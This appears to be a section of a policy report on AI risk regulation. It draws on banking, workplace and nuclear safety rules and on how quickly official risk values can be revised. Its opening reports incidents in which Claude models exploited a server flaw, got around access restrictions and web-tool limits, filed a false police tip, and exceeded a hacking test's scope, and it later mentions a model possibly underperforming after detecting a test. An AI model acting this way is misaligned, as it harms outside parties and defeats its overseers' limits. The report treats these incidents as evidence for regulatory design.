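Recent incidents at Anthropic are among the hazards the official model leaves out. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of action by its Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites. It also got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local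 agencies.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The site marked the tip as spam, and the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October. Anthropic attributes most of the reported behaviour to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping.

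The cyber model's exposure factor for staff-only use would have put this risk at about zero. A capability threshold would probably have missed it too, because filling in a form takes little skill.

Anthropic says the October cases had minimal real-world impact, so they don't show that the missing harm is large. Other incidents were more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four break-ins at real websites during hacking tests, the three already described and one from January. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. In another hacking exercise, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs the model went beyond the test's intended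 scope and affected real people and organisations.

A regulator could now write a pathway for such actions:

expected harm = number of agent runs × chance of an unsanctioned action × harm per action

The figure of nine runs in 43 can't be used as the value for the middle term, because ordinary customers don't run hacking exercises with the safeguards off. But the previously unforeseen hazard is at least known now, even though there is no good data on it.

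Finding these cases took a large search. Anthropic's first scan missed the fourth break-in, which was discovered only in August, while staff were assembling transcripts for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged in the first stage of that scan, and found no other cases as severe. A developer that never searched would have had nothing to report, so any rule for unmodelled hazards has to include a duty to search.

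### Extra capital at the supervisor's discretion

Bank regulators have long accepted that their formulas are incomplete. Toronto Centre's *Pillar 2 and Beyond* explains that the Basel rules of 2004 have three pillars: formulas for capital, review by supervisors, and public disclosure.

Under the second pillar, a bank must assess all its material risks, including those it can't measure precisely. The Basel Committee's *Four key principles* says that if a bank finds a loan much riskier than its official risk weight implies, it should account for the difference. The bank must also show that its capital target is well founded. If its assessment is unsatisfactory, the supervisor can demand more capital, restrict dividends or require better controls without waiting for a loss or a broken rule. For the unrated loan of 100 in the earlier example, an add-on of 2% of risk-weighted assets would raise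 the required capital from 8 to 10.

The weak point is the supervisor's willingness to act. In 2023 the European Court of Auditors found that the European Central Bank had not raised capital requirements proportionately for banks with higher credit risks. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March of that year, largely because rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds, a risk the Basel formulas leave to supervisors. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, and the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its supervisors had not pushed hard enough for fixes.

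The Basel Committee handles uncertainty that affects all banks through its formulas, and uncertainty about one bank through supervisory review. An AI regulator could do the same, accounting for doubts about criminals' behaviour in the common limit and leaving doubts about one developer's logging to that developer's supervisor.

### A charge for risks without enough prices

Banks that model their own trading losses face a more mechanical rule. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank can include a market risk in its main model only if it has seen at least 100 real prices in the past 12 months, or at least 24 with no fewer than four in any 90-day period. At most one price a day counts. Otherwise, the bank must leave the risk out of the model and hold separate capital for it, based on the loss in an extreme scenario.

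The burden is again on the bank. The supervisor can also reject data that meet the required count but are otherwise unsuitable. EU law, as set out in a Council of the EU text, provides for an official extreme scenario when a bank can't produce one or the supervisor is dissatisfied with the bank's version. Under the Basel standard, the fallback is the largest possible loss. Britain's bank regulator, the PRA, went further in *Internal model approach* (2023) and proposed a charge for "risks not in model" in addition to the one for missing prices. The EU and Britain have postponed the new market risk rules, so there is little enforcement record to judge.

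The idea only partly transfers to AI. A public body could assign a pathway a fixed, harsh value until it had, say, three comparable uplift trials, and only then include it in the model. But a bank can escape the charge by finding more prices, whereas a developer can't collect data on biological attacks. The largest possible loss is also unusable as a fallback for biology, because every system would fail. And somebody has to name a risk before counting its prices or trials, so this test can't catch risks nobody has thought of.

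### General duties in American safety law

A general duty clause covers hazards that no specific rule mentions. The US workplace safety law of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The government doesn't have to wait for an accident, but it must prove that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognized it, that it was likely to cause such harm, and that a feasible remedy existed.

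That standard is hard to meet. After a killer whale killed a trainer at SeaWorld in 2010, the government won its case, but the appeal lasted until 2014 and the fine for the violation was $7,000. In 2019 a federal review commission threw out a citation over a roofer's death in hot weather because the government had proved neither that a hazard existed under the clause nor that there was a feasible remedy. The standard also excludes hazards that no one has yet recognised.

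The Clean Air Act has a broader clause for chemical accidents. Since 1990, anyone who handles an extremely hazardous substance has had to identify the hazards, run a safe site and limit the damage from any release. The duty covers unlisted substances and any quantity. EPA has to prove a breach, usually by comparing the site with industry codes, but it can act before anything leaks. EPA has often used the clause against refrigeration plants that hold less than 10,000 pounds of ammonia, the threshold for its detailed rules.

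This general duty arguably covered the ammonium nitrate in West, Texas, but it had no effect because nobody enforced it there before the explosion. The federal workplace safety agency had last inspected the depot in 1985. A general duty works best where inspectors visit and written industry codes describe good practice. AI has few inspectors and few such codes.

### What the AI rules require

The EU's Code of Practice already requires signatories to look beyond a fixed list of risks. They must assess the four risks the code names, which are CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they must also list other possible risks, using incident reports, monitoring after release and official guidance. Their evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected abilities.

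The code also requires a new full assessment when the reasons for accepting a risk no longer hold, and an early review of the developer's framework after serious incidents or near misses. The developer makes the first judgement in each case and must justify it to the AI Office. Developers may decline to sign the code and show compliance in another way. The Commission could not enforce the underlying law until August 2026, so it is too early to say how well this works.

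California's SB 53 is narrower. The framework it requires only has to cover catastrophic risks as the statute defines them, and the law imposes no general duty to find and control other hazards. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of these incidents mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The false police tip would probably not qualify, though it might count as a near miss under the EU code.

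A statutory list still helps with the hazards it names. Anterola and colleagues report that version 3.0 of Anthropic's voluntary policy, from February 2026, dropped cyberattacks as a category. The separate framework Anthropic published to comply with SB 53 does cover them.

### A trigger based on the speed of progress

AI that automates AI research has no record of past harm to model, and it could lead to disaster by more than one route. It could speed up every other risk, and defences might not keep pace. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a trigger that doesn't require an estimate of harm. Stronger safeguards would apply once an AI system causes progress to run at least five times faster than the earlier trend and this faster pace lasts at least three months.

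They derive this from the companies' own policies. OpenAI's policy refers to a fivefold speed-up sustained for "several months", and Anthropic's to a doubling, measured as two years' progress in one. If "several" means three, both produce the same progress beyond the trend:

(5 − 1) × 3 months = (2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 months of normal progress

To measure speed, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The calculation compares a company's latest model with an earlier one released at least three months before:

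speed = (new score − earlier score) ÷ time between releases

Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, about 134 days after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145, which is a gain of 43.6 points a year. The baseline, from two Claude models released in 2024 and 2025, is 16.4 points a year. Progress was therefore 2.66 times the baseline, well below the threshold of five. The result is fairly robust, since the baseline would have to be about half as high for Mythos Preview to reach the threshold.

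That threshold is high. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November, and the score would have had to rise by about 34 points in those five months to set off the trigger. By comparison, the score rose 39 points in the 25 months from Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to Mythos Preview.

The rule can also miss sustained fast progress. A company that kept progressing at 2.66 times the trend would never trigger it, yet after about seven months the company would have gained a full year of extra progress, the amount the rule's derivation treats as equivalent to its threshold. A better trigger would add up the extra progress over any period of up to a year. On the same scale, starting from Opus 4.5, that trigger would apply by November 2026 to any Anthropic model scoring about 178 or more.

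Anterola and colleagues acknowledge other problems. Faster progress may come from more computing power, though they argue that it deserves a response whatever the cause. A company could delay a release to lower its measured speed. The trigger also measures only progress made before the new model could contribute to research. Anthropic calculates its scores with its own selection of benchmarks, so they aren't comparable with Epoch's public ones. A regulator would need its own index and the dates when models finish training.

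### A duty, an add-on or a suspension

A public body could cover the remaining gaps by imposing a general duty, adding a fixed margin to every official figure, or adopting a suspension rule. Under a suspension rule, a pass would stop counting after a defined warning event until officials had reviewed the hazard.

| Rule | What sets it off | Who must prove what | Clarity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
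| General duty | A serious hazard the developer knew of or should have found | Regulator proves the breach | Low | Broad |
| Fixed add-on | Nothing, since it always applies | Nobody | High | Very narrow |
| Suspension | An event on a published list | Regulator shows the event occurred, then developer shows the hazard is under control | Fairly high | Any hazard that gives a warning |

The add-on is simple but achieves little. With a limit of $1 billion, raising every figure by 25% changes the result only for systems with figures between $0.8 billion and $1 billion. The public body could get the same results by lowering the limit to $0.8 billion. Haiku's official figure for internal use would still be about zero.

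Suspension has a precedent in nuclear safety. American reactor operators must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within eight hours if a plant is in an "unanalyzed condition" that significantly degrades its safety. For AI, the listed events could include an unsanctioned action against an outside party, activity that crosses the speed trigger, or observed harm far above the official estimate. The suspension should cover only the affected use. After the October cases, it would have covered live web access for agents under test. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off that access for its internal evaluations anyway.

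Developers would have a reason to hide events that would suspend their pass. The penalty for concealment therefore has to be much worse than a suspension, and the regulator needs access to stored logs. A suspension should have a time limit, after which officials either lift it or start the formal process of adding a pathway to the model.

Suspension looks like the best main rule because developers can tell in advance what will trigger it, but it can't help with a hazard whose first sign is a catastrophe. As a backstop, the regulator should keep developers under a general duty of safety, with a specific obligation to search for unexpected behaviour. That obligation is easier to enforce than the general duty because an inspector can check whether the search took place.

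### Whether a pass should limit liability

Developers will probably want protection from lawsuits in return for accepting an official model. American law gives such protection to some medical devices. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that patients generally can't use state law to challenge the design of a device that federal regulators approved after a full review, which took about 1,200 hours. In 1996 the court had refused the same protection to a device cleared after a shorter review averaging 20 hours. For most other products, meeting a safety regulation is evidence of care, but a jury can still find that the company should have done more.

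A pass under the official model should count as strong evidence of reasonable care for the pathways in the model, provided the developer measured honestly. Blaming a developer for an uplift value it had no power to change would be unfair. A pass should not count as evidence of care for hazards outside the model, since nobody examined them.

The developer should also lose the protection if it knew the model was wrong. Under workplace safety law, an employer that follows a specific safety standard normally satisfies its general duty to protect workers from the same hazard, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that this doesn't hold if the employer knows the standard is inadequate.

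Full immunity would remove a financial reason for the developer to search 481 million transcripts for problems. But liability is a weak substitute for regulation, because a hospital hit by ransomware would struggle to prove that the attack would have failed without an AI system, and a catastrophe could cost more than the developer is worth.

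## How fast the official model can be revised

An official value can be accurate when the public body adopts it and badly wrong a year later, because AI systems, attackers and defences all change. The revision lag is the time between such a change and the matching change in the official model. If a measured quantity doubles every d months and a revision takes r months, the old value is out by this factor when the new one arrives:

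error = 2^(r ÷ d)

If the quantity being modeled doubles every four months, a model that lags by 24 months is off by a factor of 64. A 12-month lag reduces the error to a factor of 8, and a three-month lag reduces it to about 1.7.

The formula assumes that the official value should rise in proportion to the measured quantity, but harm doesn't always grow in proportion to capability. In the cyber example, most of the added harm doesn't depend on the test score, so a system that completes 60% of runs instead of 30% causes only 15% more added harm ($67.9 billion instead of $58.9 billion). If a value should grow with the square root of capability, a 12-month lag leaves it off by a factor of 2.8 instead of 8.

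Developers submit new test scores for each system, so better scores can be used without revising the model. The delay in revision affects the values that the public body sets.

### Current rates of change

| Measured quantity | Doubling time | Error after 3 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of software task AI can complete | 4 months | 1.7 | 8 | 64 |
| AI's efficiency with experimental computing | 3 months | 2 | 16 | 256 |
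| AI's final score on the same research tasks | 14.6 months | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| New AI computing capacity added per quarter | 9 months | 1.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 |

The first row comes from METR, which measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to do it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the four-month figure. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however the human times were treated. A 10% change would put the error after a year at a factor of about 6.6 to 10. The task lengths themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which equals nearly five months of progress.

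The next two rows come from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), in which AI systems designed experiments for eight AI research problems and a fixed coding agent ran them. *TasteVal* compared how much computing the systems and human experts needed to reach the same score. The best systems' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The 95% interval runs from 1.7 to 5.0 months, so the error after a year could be a factor of anywhere from 5 to about 130. The systems' final scores, ignoring the computing they used, show no acceleration. A public body that chose the wrong one of these two measures would make a far larger mistake than one that misjudged METR's doubling time by 10%.

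The last row comes from the research group Epoch AI, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*.

Doubling times can also shrink. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's study of Anthropic found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times). If a quantity that doubled every four months now doubles every two, a one-year lag produces a 64-fold error instead of an 8-fold one.

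Naam (2026) objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks overstate what AI does in practice. He compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

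This is a good reason not to apply a benchmark trend directly to harm, but it is weaker for hacking than for most office work, because a hacker can tell at once whether a break-in worked. AI has improved fastest on tasks with that kind of automatic check. It still lags on work that needs judgement, and METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI systems designed for them were useful. The model's values for cyberattacks will therefore probably need revising sooner than its values for the stages of a biological attack that depend on judgement and hands-on skill.

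### What goes out of date

Tests become outdated first, as Cybench did when scores reached about 93%. From May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Once a test is saturated, scores can't rise with ability, so the official model understates the ability of newer systems by more each month.

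Uplift conversions become outdated because they rely on trials and expert judgements about older systems, but updating them after every new result risks reacting to noise. Anterola and colleagues list Anthropic's trials of how much its models help experts plan a biological attack. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small, the company published no confidence intervals, and the newer model may have underperformed because it detected the test. A public body that updated its value after each result would have raised it and then lowered it, perhaps because of noise.

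The no-AI baseline becomes harder to interpret as capable downloadable models spread. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline test in which GLM 5.3, a downloadable model, broke into six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from published security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. Criminals will keep this ability whatever a regulator decides about the next system.

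As an invented example, suppose cybercrime would cost $500 billion a year without AI and $540 billion with the models already in circulation, and a new system would raise the total to $540.6 billion. That total is $40.6 billion above the fixed no-AI baseline but only $0.6 billion above the moving baseline of the current world. If the limit on added harm is $1 billion, the new system fails under the fixed baseline and passes under the moving one.

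A fixed baseline can require safeguards on a system that is no more dangerous than free alternatives. OpenAI's policy on biological risk uses a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. A moving baseline lets harm build up, since ten successive systems could each add $0.9 billion of harm and still pass. An official model could use the moving baseline for each system and set a separate limit on the total harm the industry has added since a fixed year.

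The official uplift value can also become too high as defences improve. If browser makers delivered fixes to users sooner, for example, the Firefox attack would be worth less. Falling AI prices can make the value too low. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. An attacker can therefore buy more attempts each year with the same budget, even if no better system appears.

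### Revision times in other fields

| Field | Revision | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | International standard of December 2017, proposed in its current US form in March 2026 | Over 8 years, with no final US rule |
| Chemicals | EPA's formaldehyde assessment, from the 2010 draft to the final version in August 2024 | 14 years |
| Structures | Second generation of Eurocodes, from the Commission's request in 2012 to the planned withdrawal of the old codes in March 2028 | Over 15 years |
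| Bank stress tests | New recession scenario, from the October draft to results in June | About 8 months |

At a four-month doubling time, 14 years is 42 doublings, too many for the formula to be meaningful. Structural engineers can tolerate a slow process because concrete and snow change little from decade to decade.

Regulators have to update banking rules as banks adapt to them, but correcting a rule can take longer than introducing it. After the first Basel standard of 1988, regulators took 16 years to let banks use their own credit models, and American regulators took another 22 years to propose dropping those models.

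In July 2025 EPA announced that it would close the research office that housed its Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), the programme that publishes many of the agency's toxicity values. An official value can stay in force after the people who maintained it have left, so an AI regulator needs a plan for values that nobody can update.

The Federal Reserve moves faster because each year it changes the stress test's scenario and collects new data, while most of the equations can stay the same. An AI regulator could similarly review the equations yearly and update the fastest-changing values more often.

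### What the European Union can change without a new law

The AI Act lets the Commission amend the training-computation threshold of 10^25 operations by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not require reopening the statute. After adoption, the European Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. At a four-month doubling time, the objection period alone produces an error of a factor of 1.7 to 2.8. Drafting the act and consulting national experts add more time.

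This power covers the thresholds, benchmarks and indicators for deciding which AI models pose systemic risk. It doesn't let the Commission impose official uplift or harm values on every developer, so a binding risk model would need its own legal basis.

The Code of Practice is easier to change because it is voluntary, and the Commission expects to review it at least every two years. Developers must review their own safety frameworks more often under the code, at least once a year and sooner if their models' capabilities or the effectiveness of their safeguards change notably, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. They must also estimate when their models will pass the highest risk tier reached so far. The AI Office could use those estimates to schedule its own work, so that a harder test is ready before the model that needs it.

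### Five faster designs

The least disruptive change is to put the values in an annex that the public body can amend alone, while the equations and the limit on harm stay in the main rule. A revision might then take three to six months instead of years, but the legislature would lose some control. An uplift value can determine whether a company may offer its product freely, so courts would probably ask whether officials had made a political choice that elected representatives should have made. The main rule should therefore state which evidence justifies a change and how large a change the annex procedure allows.

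An uplift value could expire after 12 months unless the public body renewed it with current evidence. This would force a decision and prevent neglect, but the effect depends on what replaces the expired value. A protective default would make developers bear the burden of the public body's delay, while dropping the pathway from the model would set its official harm to zero and leave the public exposed to the risk. An overworked unit may also renew every value without reviewing the evidence, so renewal should require a short published comparison between the old value and any new trials, incidents or test results.

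Automatic indexing removes the wait. The public body sets a starting value and a doubling time, and the official value rises each month by formula:

new value = starting value × 2^(months elapsed ÷ d)

The formula works only if d, the doubling time, is right. If the formula uses four months but the true doubling time is three, the official value after a year is half what it should be. If the true doubling time is 14.6 months, the official value is about 4.5 times what it should be. *TasteVal* reports doubling times of both three and 14.6 months for the same systems.

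The choice of scale also affects how fast the official value rises. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a human 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily with length for longer tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An index that treated them as equal steps would raise the official value too quickly over the first range and too slowly over the second.

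Forecasts wouldn't solve this. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted that the best AI system would handle 24-hour software tasks by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By early March the estimate for one new system was already about 12 hours, up from about 5 for the previous leader, and Cotra called her forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The 12-hour estimate had an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the current value was too uncertain for an index to follow closely.

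Some triggers, like the fivefold speed trigger for automated AI research, already use a trend instead of a fixed level. Anthropic's policy sets its threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research, provided AI is a plausible cause. The company told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. METR's estimate is about 2, with an interval from 1.3 to 3, so the published figures can't settle whether Anthropic has met the threshold. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

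A trend-based trigger also needs a fixed reference period. If the reference period moves forward each year, a permanent doubling of speed soon becomes part of the baseline and the trigger stops responding to it. Anthropic's wording avoids this problem.

An emergency multiplier lets the public body act within days. After a defined event, such as a downloadable model completing an attack that previously required experts, the body would multiply every uplift value on the affected pathways by 3 for 90 days. A system with an official figure of $0.4 billion would rise to $1.2 billion and need stronger safeguards. The multiplier covers pathways whose values have suddenly become doubtful, while a suspension deals with hazards outside the model.

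The multiplier of 3 would be a guess, and it would affect developers who had nothing to do with the event. After a frightening incident, officials would also feel pressure to use the power even if the values were correct. But governments already act quickly in such cases, as the US government did when it imposed export controls on Fable 5. Companies could plan around a multiplier with a published cause, size and end date more easily than around an improvised order.

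Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, go further and propose continual estimation. Their program predicts how a deployed AI system will interact with its surroundings and measures how far actual behaviour departs from the prediction. It then infers whether the training data, the hardware or the AI model is the likely source, updates its estimate, and adjusts the system to keep risk within a budget:

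risk from data + risk from hardware + risk from model ≤ total budget

Under stated assumptions, the paper proves limits on false alarms and on how long the program takes to detect a change. But the program never observes the harm itself, so someone has to supply the harm values and the acceptable budget, which are central parts of an official model. The basic version, which Banerjee and Raju call a first approximation, also leaves out human oversight, outside tools and the setting in which people use the system, all of which affect exposure.

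Continual estimation could still help the public body notice when one developer's safeguards were weakening, but it would be a poor basis for a binding figure. A developer could fall out of compliance overnight without changing its product, and the disputed estimate would have been replaced by the time an appeal reached a judge.

### Consultation, certainty and lobbying

A 30-day public comment period, like the one for the Fed's scenarios, adds about 19% to the error at a four-month doubling time. Two weeks of testing, the low end of what METR needs for one system, adds about 8%. Most of the delay in the slow cases comes from unfinished evidence, political disputes and repeated reviews, so skipping public comment would save little time and lose the chance to catch mistakes.

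Frequent revision gives lobbyists more chances to influence the model. Developers can afford to send specialists to every round, while a hospital that might suffer an attack probably can't. A rule could reduce this advantage by making the independent panel's proposed value take effect unless the public body rejects it and publishes its reasons. Lobbyists would then have to persuade officials to overrule the panel openly, which is harder than persuading them to wait.

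Developers also need to know which values will apply to a system they have already started to build. The public body could publish changes on two fixed dates a year and use the emergency multiplier only for changes needed between those dates. It could also promise to assess each system using the values in force when its developer submitted the final test results. That promise would need to expire after perhaps six months, because otherwise a developer could submit results early to lock in favourable values and then keep selling the system under them for years.

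### Who bears the error in the meantime

An outdated value can be too low or too high. When the public body proposes a new one, it must decide which value applies during the review. In these invented cases, the limit is again $1 billion a year, and the proposed value is correct.

| Interim rule | Old figure $0.8 billion, proposed $1.6 billion | Old figure $1.2 billion, proposed $0.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
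| Keep the old value | No safeguards, so the public bears the risk | Safeguards, so the developer bears an unnecessary cost |
| Use the proposed value | Safeguards | No safeguards |
| Use the higher value | Safeguards | Safeguards, so the developer bears an unnecessary cost |

Keeping the old value favours the developer whenever danger is rising, even though it looks neutral. Using the proposed value at once gives the right answer in both columns only because the proposal is correct here. If the proposed $0.4 billion were a mistake, the public body would have removed safeguards before anyone could object.

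Where the harm could be catastrophic, the better interim rule is to use the higher of the current and proposed risk values. Increases then take effect immediately, while reductions wait for consultation. An unnecessary safeguard costs the developer money for a few months, but nobody can recall a downloadable model after release. Still, a small company might lose its market while it waits for a reduction.

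If the public body hasn't confirmed an increase within six months, the old value should return, and officials should need new evidence to propose the same increase again. Otherwise, they could keep any increase in place indefinitely by starting a review and never finishing it.
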